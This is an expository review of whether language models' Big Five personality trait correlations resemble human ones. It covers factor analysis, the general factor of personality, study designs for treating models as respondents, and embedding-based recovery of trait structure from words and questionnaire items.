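# Whether language models' trait correlations mirror human personality structure

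## Personality traits, factor analysis and what counts as a respondent

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how someone behaves, feels and thinks, such as talkativeness, tidiness or a quick temper. Certain traits tend to occur together. People who call themselves talkative usually call themselves energetic too, and people with tidy desks tend to be punctual. Psychologists have mapped these correlations for about ninety years, and today they most often summarize them with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (self-control, diligence), extraversion (energy, sociability), agreeableness (kindness, trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood).

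Large language models, programs that learn to continue text from a vast amount of human writing, can fill in the same questionnaires. Their answers yield trait scores, and researchers can correlate those scores as they do people's. Whether the resulting pattern resembles the human one matters in practice. If a model's traits are correlated as people's are, a developer who makes the model more agreeable can use human data to guess roughly what else will change. Human data can't support that guess if the pattern comes only from the wording of the questions.

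### From the dictionary to the questionnaire

The Big Five came out of the study of vocabulary. According to the lexical hypothesis, the differences between people that matter to a community enter its language, and the most important ones tend to become single words. Researchers can therefore use a dictionary as a source of traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled 17,953 English terms that describe people. That is too many for people to rate themselves on, so later researchers, as *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) explains, picked a manageable subset of the words, collected ratings on them from many people, and reduced the ratings to a few dimensions.

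The first step, choosing the adjectives, depends heavily on judgement. Usually one or two researchers chose the words, removing synonyms, ambiguous words and words they thought irrelevant, and there is evidence that such choices alter the resulting trait structure. The largest set with reported ratings by 2022 was a list of 1,710 terms that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled in 1982, and only about 300 American and Australian undergraduates rated it. Goldberg's 1990 work on the Big Five used 587 adjectives, and a 1996 replication used 435. Using a similar procedure in several European and Asian languages, other researchers found six factors instead of five (the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility).

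Questionnaires came next, using short sentences instead of adjectives. A respondent rates their agreement with a statement such as "I feel comfortable around people" from 1 to 5, and the extraversion score is the average over all the extraversion items. Some items, such as "I am introverted", are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Research on language models often uses two of these questionnaires, the 50-item Big Five Markers from the International Personality Item Pool and the 60-item BFI-2.

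The Big Five is less universal than its popularity suggests. Cutler and Condon list several recent failures to recover it from scratch, particularly outside Western cultures. The "human personality structure" that models are compared with is therefore mostly the structure of Western samples.

### How strongly human traits correlate

Writers often describe the Big Five as independent of one another, and the habit has carried over into research on models. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026), which scores variants of language models on a Big Five test and relates the scores to task performance, calls the five traits "empirically orthogonal constructs", that is, uncorrelated. Human data contradict this. A widely used estimate comes from van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), in *The General Factor of Personality*, who pooled 212 samples with 144,117 people in all. *The shared variance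 amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) reproduces their correlations:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .20 | | | |
| Extraversion | .43 | .29 | | |
| Agreeableness | .21 | .43 | .26 | |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.43 | −.36 | −.36 |

When neuroticism is reversed, so that a high score means emotional stability, all ten correlations between the Big Five traits are positive, with an average of .31. The largest, .43, means that one trait accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) reports somewhat lower correlations, which commonly exceed .2 and occasionally reach .3. Part of the gap is probably due to correction for measurement error, which raises correlations. The 2026 review used corrected values wherever a source gave both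 corrected and uncorrected ones. With or without that correction, the traits are correlated. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), a book chapter that reanalyses Big Five correlations from 21 datasets, omits the model with five uncorrelated traits from its tables because that model fit so badly in every dataset.

### Factor analysis on four items

Researchers use factor analysis to reduce hundreds of items to five traits. It explains many correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Here is an invented example with four items.

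| | Talks a lot | Enjoys parties | Keeps tidy | Finishes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks a lot | 1 | .6 | .2 | .2 |
| Enjoys parties | .6 | 1 | .2 | .2 |
| Keeps tidy | .2 | .2 | 1 | .6 |
| Finishes tasks | .2 | .2 | .6 | 1 |

The two clusters here are easy to see, but finding clusters among 60 items requires a procedure such as factor analysis. It models each answer as a weighted sum of the factors plus noise specific to that item. The weights are called loadings. When the factors are uncorrelated, an item's loading on a factor is the correlation between the item and the factor, and the predicted correlation between two items is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor.

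To decide how many factors to keep, analysts look at the eigenvalue of each possible dimension of the table, which is the amount of variance it carries, counting one item's variance as 1. The four eigenvalues here are 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. An old rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, since anything lower carries less variance than a single item, and this leaves two factors. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps only dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size. The two methods can give different numbers of factors, and an analyst who wants five can set the software to extract five.

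If we extract two factors, all four items load .63 on the first. On the second, the two sociable items load .45 and the two orderly items load −.45. These loadings reproduce the correlations, because .63² + .45² is about .6 for the two sociable items and .63² − .45² is about .2 for one sociable and one orderly item. Read naively, the result is one general trait underlying all four items, plus a contrast between sociability and order.

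One can rotate the factors without changing the correlations they reproduce, much as one can turn the axes of a map without moving the towns. After a 45-degree rotation, the sociable items load .76 on the first factor and .13 on the second, with the loadings reversed for the orderly items. This is close to what psychologists call simple structure, where each item loads highly on one factor and near zero on the rest. Varimax, a common form of rotation, is designed to produce such loadings while keeping the factors uncorrelated. An oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate. In the example, each item then loads .77 on one factor and 0 on the other, and the two factors correlate at .33. All three solutions reproduce the table equally well. With only two items per factor there are others that do so too, which is one reason why real questionnaires use many more items. Choosing between the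 solutions is a matter of interpretation, and the general trait in the first becomes a correlation between two traits in the third.

The analysis so far was exploratory, meaning that any item could load on any factor. Confirmatory analysis starts from a hypothesis about which items belong to which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero, and checks how closely the implied correlations match the observed ones. Here, a model with two correlated factors of two items each fits the data. A one-factor model does not, because its least-squares fit implies a correlation of .33 for every pair of items, while the observed correlations are .6 and .2. Researchers measure the match with fit indices such as the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and many researchers look for at least .90.

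Human responses to five-factor inventories also often fit poorly in confirmatory analyses, which has led some psychologists to doubt the inventories and others to doubt the test. One reason is that items and subscales often reflect more than one trait. *A facet atlas* factor-analysed 268 facet scales, which measure narrower traits inside the Big Five such as warmth or orderliness, and found that 157 of them loaded above .25 on more than one factor. A language model whose answers lack perfect simple structure could therefore still be human-like, and its loadings have to be compared with those found in human data.

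### Is there a general factor?

All the favourable traits correlate, so a single factor might underlie them. Supporters of this idea call it the general factor of personality (GFP) and place it at the top of a hierarchy, above Stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and Plasticity (extraversion and openness). The correlations in the meta-analytic table fit this hierarchy fairly well. They average .41 among the Stability traits and .25 across the two groups, and the two Plasticity traits correlate at .43. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* applied four criteria for the number of factors to 21 datasets, and in 14 of them all four indicated a single factor.

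Researchers disagree about whether the general factor of personality is a real feature of people or a product of how they present themselves. Van der Linden and colleagues found that it was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance, which would not be expected if it were pure self-flattery. Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *The general factor of personality and job performance*, controlled for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and the relationship did not change. They interpret the factor as social effectiveness. Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017), in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP*, look for further support in research on personality disorders and on animals.

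On the other side, *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* (Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, 2020) showed that both experts and laypeople can identify the items that concern how *well* someone does something rather than what they do. Answers to those items created a higher-order factor across the inventories. The Replication Index blog post *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) cites 2006 work by Colin DeYoung, which used several methods of measurement to separate personality from method, as strong evidence that a general evaluative bias adds to the correlations. Most studies in favour of the general factor also extract it from one inventory at a time. However, when the same 680 people completed eight inventories, the Big Five were relatively independent and a one-factor model did not fit acceptably.

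The direction in which traits are scored can also make a general factor look stronger than it is. In *How important is the General Factor of Personality?*, Revelle and Wilt took 24 variables spaced evenly around a circle, so that every variable has an opposite and no general factor exists. When they reverse-scored twelve of them, a coefficient for how well the variables hang together rose from .03 to .85. Scoring every trait in its favourable direction can inflate a general factor in the same way.

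Self-presentation is unlikely to explain all of the factor, because the supervisor ratings do not come from the workers' own answers. But the ratings do not show that the factor mostly reflects real differences between people, and item phrasing clearly contributes to it. The human correlation table reflects both what people are like and how they answer questionnaires, so a language model could match it by reproducing the answering habits alone.

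### Comparing two factor structures

To say that a model's factors resemble human ones, one needs a number. The usual choice is Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, which is the cosine similarity of two columns of loadings $a$ and $b$ on the same items:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \; \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose three items load (.8, .7, .1) on a factor in a human sample and (.7, .8, .2) in a sample of model answers. The numerator is .56 + .56 + .02 = 1.14. The two sums of squares are 1.14 and 1.17, and the square root of their product is 1.155. So φ is 1.14 / 1.155, or about .99. By the usual convention, a value of .95 or more means the two factors are practically the same, and .85 to .94 means fair similarity. Factors with a lower value should not be treated as the same.

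These cut-offs are easier to meet than they seem when all the loadings share a sign. For example, loadings of (.8, .4, .6) in one sample and (.4, .8, .6) in another give a φ of .86, a "fair" match, even though the strongest item in one sample is the weakest in the other. A broad good-versus-bad factor, on which every favourable trait loads positively, will therefore have a fairly high φ with any other factor of that sort. High values are more informative for narrower factors, which have loadings near zero on most items.

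Similar loadings are one part of a stricter requirement, measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as $F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$, where $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers $x$, $w$ is the level of the trait and $v$ is the respondent's group. Two respondents with the same level of extraversion should have the same chances of giving each answer, whether they live in Boston or San Francisco. Otherwise, respondents with equal scores may have different levels of the trait. Psychologists routinely check for measurement invariance before they use a test from one human group on another.

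The condition is harder even to state for models, because it assumes that they have the trait. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked language models' answers against six defining characteristics of personality and found that none was fully met. Researchers can accept this finding and still study the correlations, because a correlation table requires only scores that vary. The meaning of the table depends on what made the scores vary, and this is where research on models differs most from research on people.

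### What counts as a respondent

In a human study each respondent is a person, but in a study of language models the researcher must decide what counts as a respondent. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model such as GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary slightly, or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. They note that earlier work had not settled on either view.

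The simplest option is to give one model the same questionnaire many times. The answers then vary only through random sampling and small differences in the prompt, and often they hardly vary at all. Sühr and colleagues could not run a factor analysis on their plain repeated runs, even with the randomness setting turned up, because the answers were so similar. Changing the language of the questions produces more variation. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) gave GPT-3 a personality questionnaire in a range of languages and found a correlation of .52 between extraversion and agreeableness across all of them, twice the human figure of .26. The pattern differed between individual languages. The same two traits correlated at .71 in Chinese, while the strongest correlation in Bulgarian was .30, between openness and agreeableness. The nearest human parallel to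 testing one model repeatedly would be one person's answers on different days, and the Big Five are not derived from data of that kind.

Personas solve the problem of missing variation. The researcher tells the model to answer as a particular person ("I love to hike") and repeats this with a hundred or a thousand different descriptions. The scores then vary because of the descriptions and what the model associates with them. If the model associates hiking with being cheerful and sociable, its hiking personas will score high on both traits, and the traits will correlate. The resulting table reflects the model's picture of how people differ, which may be very accurate, but it is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies when it has no assigned role.

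A third design treats each of many models as one respondent, which comes closest to a human sample. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ask whether Big Five inventories capture differences between models, and Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 300 items to 25 models. Here the variation comes from whatever distinguishes one model from another, such as size, training data and the developer's choices. Small samples make the correlations imprecise. With 25 independent respondents, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.11 to .62. When neuroticism is reverse-scored, all ten human correlations between the Big Five traits fall inside that range. Models are also not independent, since versions from one developer resemble each other more than they resemble unrelated models,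 so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

Finally, the respondents can be edited copies of a single model. A researcher raises one trait, for instance by training the model further on chosen examples or by adding a signal to its internal activations, and then measures all the traits again. Changes in the untargeted traits are the spillover. This is the only one of the four designs in which the researcher changes a trait directly, and its results may differ from those of the other three. Height and weight correlate across people, but an adult who gains weight does not grow taller. A correlation of .43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness across people likewise does not by itself imply that raising one in a given person or model would raise the other.

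These designs can give correlations of opposite sign. Suppose model A answers as two personas, which score 4.0 and 4.4 on agreeableness and 3.0 and 3.4 on extraversion. Model B answers as the same two personas, which score 4.6 and 5.0 on agreeableness and 2.4 and 2.8 on extraversion. Within each model the two traits rise together, but B is on average more agreeable and less extraverted than A, and the correlation across all four points is −.38. The total covariance is the average covariance within models plus the covariance between their averages. The pooled result therefore depends on how much of the variation is within models and how much is between them, and a finding about personas neither confirms nor refutes one about pools of models.

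### Three explanations and what to expect from each

Suppose that a model's traits do correlate roughly as people's do. Researchers have offered broadly three reasons, and they make different predictions.

The text explanation is that the pattern comes from human writing. People describe kind characters as warm and patient, and a model that learns to continue such descriptions learns which traits tend to occur together. This extends the lexical hypothesis from single words to whole texts. Cutler and Condon used language models' associations between adjectives, with no human ratings, to recover a structure close to the one found in surveys. If the explanation is right, a base model (one that has learned only to continue text) should already show the pattern. The pattern should hold with new wording and new items, and be clearest with personas, where the model draws most directly on what it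 has learned about people. Behaviour in a written persona should follow the same pattern, because the descriptions the model learned from are mostly about what people do.

Under the artifact explanation, item wording, response format and answering habits produce the pattern. The best-studied habit is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with an item whatever its content. Sühr and colleagues measured it as the gap between a model's average score on ordinary items and its average on reverse-keyed items after flipping the reverse-keyed scores. A consistent respondent has a gap near zero. The average gap was also near zero among more than a million people who had taken the same 50-item test online. The language models' gaps ranged from 0.6 points for GPT-4 to 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's gap was within the human range but larger than that of 89% of people.

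A habit of agreeing with items produces false correlations when respondents differ in how readily they agree. Those who agree more readily score higher on every item before the reverse-keyed items are flipped, so scales made up mostly of ordinary items rise together whatever they measure. If a scale has equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the effect cancels out in the trait score. If the correlations are an artifact of this habit, they should therefore shrink or change pattern when researchers rebalance or reword the items or change the response format. They should also have little to do with what the model does outside the questionnaire.

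*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) addresses a related concern, that training data contain the items and scoring rules of well-known inventories. A model that has seen the scoring key for the Big Five could use it to give consistent answers within each scale. The resemblance to human personality structure would then appear on a famous questionnaire and be weaker on an unfamiliar one.

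The last candidate is post-training, in which a developer turns a base model into an assistant by rewarding helpful, polite and careful answers. This pushes several favourable traits in the same direction. In a pool of models, those with more post-training would then score higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, so these traits would correlate even if nothing in the pretraining text linked them. If post-training is responsible, correlations should be weak or different among base models, the pattern should change between a base model and its assistant version, and models from the same developer should have similar profiles.

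A model's answers could show a single good-versus-bad factor, the general evaluative factor, because people often praise or condemn someone on many traits at once in the writing it learned from, because it gives socially desirable answers, or because it was trained to be a likeable assistant. All three explanations may be partly true, and because they all predict this factor, finding it is weak evidence for any of them. Researchers could separate them by comparing base models with their assistant versions, ordinary items with reverse-keyed ones, famous questionnaires with unfamiliar ones, and answers with behaviour.

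## Trait structure recovered from words and item texts alone

Researchers can test the text explanation without giving a questionnaire to people or models. If the explanation is right, factor-analyzing the similarities between a model's representations of trait words should produce factors roughly like the human ones. Cutler and Condon tried this with single adjectives in 2022, and a group at Berkeley used a different method in 2024. Both used models that are now old, and later work has mostly switched to whole questionnaire items.

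### Adjectives in a sentence with blanks

Cutler and Condon compared a language model with the human ratings from the 1996 replication of the Big Five, by Gerard Saucier and Goldberg. The raters had scored 435 familiar adjectives for how well each described themselves or someone they knew, which gave 899 sets of ratings. In that dataset an adjective is a column of 899 numbers, and two adjectives correlate when the people who score high on one also score high on the other. To get a comparable column from a language model, Cutler and Condon used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that learns by filling in missing words:

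1. They wrote the sentence "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and ___ personality", put one adjective in the last gap and left the other two gaps blank.
2. For each blank, DeBERTa computes 1,024 numbers that encode which words would fit there. Different words fit next to "rude" than next to "kind", so the numbers depend on the adjective.
3. They averaged the numbers for the two blanks, which gave each adjective one column of 1,024 numbers.
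4. They correlated the columns for all 94,395 pairs of adjectives, extracted principal components (close relatives of factors) and compared the loadings with the human ones, using Tucker's φ.

The last step is the same arithmetic that psychologists apply to people, with 1,024 coordinates in place of 899 ratings.

The model's correlation had the same sign as the human one for 75.1% of the pairs. In most of the mismatches, the human correlation was close to zero. Only 4.5% of all pairs had a statistically significant human correlation and a model correlation of the opposite sign. The model's correlations were also larger, averaging .248 in absolute value compared with .086 for the human ones. Cutler and Condon take this to mean that the model gives a clearer signal of the same structure, since human ratings contain a lot of individual noise.

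The first component grouped words such as "amiable", "sincere" and "generous", which is roughly agreeableness. The second contrasted "impetuous" and "excitable" with "sedate" and "restrained" (extraversion), and the third contrasted "exacting" and "strict" with "lax" and "gullible" (conscientiousness). Their congruences with the first three human components were .89, .79 and .79. Cutler and Condon call all three congruent, but by the cut-offs they cite, only the agreeableness component reaches even "fair" similarity.

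Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate components. The fourth component mixed them ("introspective", "philosophical", "emotional"), and only seven adjectives loaded mainly on the fifth. None of the 18 models that Cutler and Condon tried recovered either trait. They conclude that the case for counting these two among the most basic dimensions of personality is weaker than for the other three. The human ratings partly support this, since the first three human components barely changed as more were extracted, while the fourth and fifth were much less clear. Another possible explanation is that the method fails to detect the two traits.

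The three-component result was fairly robust. It held for seven of eight sentence wordings and for word lists of 83 to 17,913 terms. The choice of model mattered more. Larger and better models came closer to the human structure, while a model trained on electronic health records did poorly. A model built to detect toxic comments produced a single factor, so training a model to separate good from bad can apparently reduce its trait structure to one dimension. Cutler and Condon acknowledge that they tried many models and sentences before choosing the main ones, so the main congruences they report are probably slightly too high.

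The most useful feature of this experiment for studying model personality is that DeBERTa answered no questionnaire items. Acquiescence and social desirability on the model's side therefore can't have produced the match, and the human ratings had already been adjusted for differences in response style between raters. DeBERTa is also not an assistant, so a model can recover a rough version of the human structure without the kind of post-training that makes chatbots polite.

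### Adjectives as descriptions of a story's author

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, worked with models that predict the next word, mainly from the Llama 3 family. They gave the model a personal story, asked for one adjective describing its author, and recorded the log-probability of each of 100 trait adjectives from a list by Goldberg. Each story became a row and each adjective a column. Common adjectives are likely after any story, so they centred the values on zero to remove that bias. They then applied singular value decomposition to the resulting table $X$:

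$$X = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

$V$ holds the adjectives' loadings on each dimension, $U$ holds each story's position on each dimension, and the diagonal entries $\sigma_k$ of $\Sigma$ give the dimensions' sizes. The five largest dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance, calculated as $\sum_{k\le 5}\sigma_k^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$. Suh and colleagues used the adjectives with large loadings to match these dimensions, in order of size, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

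Much of this result's apparent advantage over Cutler and Condon's comes from the stories, which GPT-4 wrote under instructions to express given Big Five traits. The five recovered dimensions therefore largely reflect the five used to write the stories. The 74.3% is high mostly because little else varied between the stories; in Saucier and Goldberg's human ratings, five components accounted for 22.4%. The experiment also cannot show how the traits correlate, because the researchers' way of combining the assigned traits fixed their correlations across stories, and singular value decomposition returns uncorrelated dimensions regardless.

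Suh and colleagues show that a model can translate a described character into the right adjectives, and that base models do this at least as well as assistants. When they used the dimensions to guess whether each author was high or low on each trait, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was right 79.1% of the time on average and the assistant version 70.7%. The base version was also more accurate for both 8-billion-parameter models, but one point less accurate for Llama 3 70B.

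### From adjectives to questionnaire items

Questionnaire items are sentences, so comparing them requires an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is near 1 for paraphrases.

In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) tried to use the text of two items to predict how people's answers to them correlate. They found that an ordinary embedding model is bad at recognizing opposites. It gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of .32 with "I make friends easily" and .35 with "I keep in the background", although people who agree with the party item tend to disagree with the background one. All three sentences share a topic and a grammatical form, which pushes every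 similarity above zero.

They dealt with this in two further rounds of training. The first used about 570,000 sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence contradicts the other, with negative target values for contradictory pairs. The second used 74,339 pairs of survey items and their observed correlations in human data. They then registered their predictions for new items before collecting the answers. The predicted correlations correlated with the observed ones at .59 for pairs of items and .84 for pairs of whole scales, which corresponds to about 35% and 71% of the variance. Scales presumably do better because errors on single items partly cancel when many are combined.

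The .59 and .84 show how much of the human pattern is predictable from wording, but they overstate what ordinary text contains, because the model was trained on tens of thousands of human correlations. Wulff and Mata (2025) also trained their model on known correlations, for 200,000 item pairs. They placed 4,452 items, 459 scales and 277 construct names in one space, then looked for scales with different names but nearly the same content, or the same name but different content. They flagged 504 candidates. To get around the problem of opposites, they used only the absolute values of the correlations. In an earlier version of their work, similarities from an OpenAI embedding model without this training correlated at only .22 with the human correlations.

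Newer models are better at recovering trait structure without human answers. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) embedded each item of the 50-item Big Five Markers with the open model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and factor-analysed the similarities between the embeddings. They compared the results with 874,434 people's answers to the same items. Similarity between embeddings correlated at .46 with similarity in answers. Their criteria for the number of factors tied between five and six, and they kept five. Three of these corresponded mostly to single traits, and the other two mixed most of the extraversion items with five of the agreeableness items. Congruence with the best-matching human factor ranged from .92 for openness to .52 for agreeableness.

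Openness, which Cutler and Condon could not find among adjectives, was the best-recovered factor among items, while agreeableness went from best recovered among adjectives to worst among items. The personality structure recovered from text therefore depends on whether the researcher uses words or sentences, and on which ones. Questionnaire developers also write the items for each trait to belong together, so part of what the model recovers is the questionnaire's design.

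Items from the same trait that point in opposite directions had an average similarity of .58, about the same as the .57 for items from different traits. Reversing the sign of the reverse-keyed items' vectors did not improve the match with raw answers. This problem with opposites may bear on how chatbots answer questionnaires, because a system that responded to an item's topic and ignored its direction would agree with both "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", which a psychologist would score as acquiescence.

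Another way to recover negative correlations is to subtract the questionnaire's average vector from each item's vector, which removes what all the items have in common. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, did this for a 57-item questionnaire on human values such as security and hedonism. The adjusted similarities explained 55% of the variance in how the value dimensions relate in human data, without further training on human answers. For three personality inventories, they report only the weaker result that the method widens the range of correlations.

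### Separating wording from psychological signal

Similar items may get similar answers because of shared words, shared meaning, or a real connection in the people who answer. Several papers from 2026 try to separate these explanations.

Shared words seem to account for the smaller part of the structure recovered from item texts. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) generated 30 paraphrases of each item, banned the questionnaire's stock phrases from them, and averaged the paraphrases' vectors. The expected grouping of items survived in all three questionnaires they tested, although none was a Big Five inventory. They caution that a structure found in item texts is not evidence of validity, even when it resembles the structure in people's answers, because the people who wrote the items put it there.

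Shared meaning also accounts for some correlations between questionnaires from different traditions. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, compared a Big Five inventory with an inventory of maladaptive traits in 502 German-speaking people. Scales that were further apart in meaning correlated more weakly, and distance in meaning explained up to 37% of the variance in the size of the correlations. The exact percentage is uncertain, because there were only about 30 pairs of scales and four of the twelve models showed no significant effect on the German items.

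*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026), a paper on scoring psychiatric questionnaires from recorded speech, explains how wording alone can create a human-looking structure. A program embeds what a person says as a vector $e$, embeds the items as the columns of a matrix $A$, and scores each item by its similarity to the speech, $p = A^{\top}e$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the speech vectors, the covariance of the item scores is $A^{\top}\Sigma A$. If speech varies equally in all directions and contains no information about anyone's symptoms, $\Sigma$ is proportional to the identity matrix, and the item scores have exactly the correlations in $A^{\top}A$, the table of similarities between the item texts. Lin calls this the wording null.

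For example, suppose one item has the vector (1, 0) and another has (.6, .8), so their cosine similarity is .6. If the random speech vectors $(e_1, e_2)$ have independent coordinates of equal variance, the item scores are $e_1$ and $.6e_1 + .8e_2$, which correlate at .6. The correlation depends only on the items, because the "respondents" are pure noise.

Lin tested whether correlations between items scored from speech reflect more than the items' wording, using clinical interviews with 275 people who had also filled in questionnaires on depression and post-traumatic stress. In the first sample of 189, these correlations matched the item wording at .68 and people's own answers at .42. After Lin adjusted for wording, the match with people's answers fell to .03. In the second sample it fell from .36 to .13. Lin found no structure beyond wording in the registered tests, but in Lin's simulations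 those tests detected a moderate amount only 15% of the time.

Lin then swapped the questionnaire answers so that each participant had someone else's. The agreement between the two correlation structures did not change, because a table of correlations across people does not record which person is which. When Lin compared scores person by person, they did track distress, and one depression score derived from speech correlated at .54 with the person's own questionnaire total. Matching correlation tables therefore do not show that individual scores are valid. Likewise, a pool of language models could reproduce the human table perfectly even if each model's scores were unrelated to how that model behaves.

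### Clusters that do not resemble the Big Five

Not every reasonable analysis of trait words recovers the Big Five, or even most of it. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) embedded 2,818 trait adjectives and grouped them with k-means, which assigns each word to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They chose six clusters by trial and error. The most cohesive cluster consisted of words such as "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unlikable", which share a negative tone and, mostly, a negative prefix.

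The clusters also failed to describe how Reddit communities differ in a sample of a million comments. One negative cluster accounted for more than 83% of all adjective uses in most communities. A model based on 50 standard Big Five adjectives separated the communities better, for example by finding the most conscientiousness-related language in a forum on ADHD. When Bouguettaya and Stuart clustered 300 personality items instead of adjectives, they found groups for all of the Big Five except extraversion.

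This result probably does not refute Cutler and Condon. Opposites such as "talkative" and "silent" sit at the two ends of one factor, but clustering can only put words together or apart, so it cannot represent that relationship. Bouguettaya and Stuart also embedded the adjectives on their own, whereas Cutler and Condon put them into a sentence about somebody's personality. And when Bouguettaya and Stuart measured how well each set of groups fitted the 300 items, the Big Five scored only slightly higher than their own clusters (.312 against .308). But the failure does show that recovering the human-like structure depends on choosing a sentence that makes the model treat the words as descriptions of a person, and then analysing the output as psychologists analyse ratings.

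The good-versus-bad dimension is easier to find. Bouguettaya and Stuart suggest that their broad negative clusters reflect the general factor of personality, and cite a 2025 analysis of internet text by van der Linden and colleagues in which a similar factor was the largest. All three explanations predict such a factor, so finding it in text does little to distinguish between them.

### Matching human correlations without traits

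The random speakers in the wording null have no traits, yet their item scores correlate. The same algebra applies to language models answering a questionnaire. Suppose each persona, or each model in a pool, corresponds to an arbitrary direction in the space of meanings and agrees with an item to the extent that the item points the same way. Its answers will be consistent with one another, and across many such respondents the items will correlate roughly as their texts do. Because text similarity predicts a fair part of the human correlations, the models' correlations will partly resemble them. This can happen even if the models have no traits such as kindness or anxiety and their answers are unrelated to anything they do elsewhere.

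The text explanation and the artifact explanation both imply a match with human data, and embeddings don't separate the two. The vectors for "talkative" and "chatty" are similar because the words mean nearly the same thing, while those for "kind" and "patient" may be similar partly because writers use both words to describe the same people.

Cutler and Condon hold that even in humans, most of the shared signal in adjective ratings is semantic. They distinguish this from an older and more radical claim by the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder, that ratings mostly reflect the rater's ideas about which words belong together and hardly reflect the person rated. The distinction matters a great deal for human samples, and psychologists can test it by having several people rate the same person. D'Andrade and Shweder's claim is close to the default assumption for a language model.

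The informative cases are therefore those in which item wording and human answers group the items differently. Yanitski and Westbury describe one from a 2026 study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and colleagues. Insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the item texts, plausibly because the two occur together in the body but are described differently. A model could reproduce that factor in its answers only if it had learned something about people beyond what the items mean. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) provides strong evidence that the language models it tested have learned how traits correlate in people. The models predicted people's results on other psychological scales from their Big Five answers, and the correlations between the predicted scales tracked the human ones with an R² above .89, well above what similarity of meaning could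 achieve. This result leaves open whether the models' own traits, if they have any, correlate in the same way.

Among the Big Five traits, extraversion correlates more strongly with openness than with agreeableness in people, but it groups with agreeableness in the item texts. If a model's answers tie extraversion more closely to agreeableness than to openness, that pattern more likely comes from the wording of the items than from human trait correlations. GPT-3's multilingual answers show an unusually strong link between extraversion and agreeableness, which suggests that wording is the source, though this evidence comes from one old model.

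## Trait directions inside a model compared with human impressions of characters

People have beliefs about which traits go together. Someone who hears that a new colleague is warm, for example, will probably expect her to be generous too. Psychologists call these beliefs an implicit personality theory. A language model trained on millions of descriptions of people could learn the same associations. Its trait correlations would then reflect how people describe one another, which may differ from how people behave.

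Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, looked for this pattern of beliefs in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Alibaba. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. Geng and colleagues had the model act out hundreds of traits and compared the resulting activations with human ratings of fictional characters. Cutler and Condon also used a model's internal numbers, but took them from one sentence with blanks.

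### Two tables for the same traits

The human ratings come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate characters such as Hermione Granger on scales between two opposites, for example from cowardly (1) to brave (100). The November 2023 release contains 77.4 million ratings by 3.4 million anonymous raters. Geng and colleagues dropped scales about age, looks or occupation, and scales on which few characters scored near the ends, which left 414 traits and 2,000 characters. They averaged the ratings for each character on each trait, with a median of 26 raters per average, and correlated every pair of traits across the characters. When they split the raters randomly into halves and computed the correlations separately for each half, the two sets agreed almost perfectly (r = .998).

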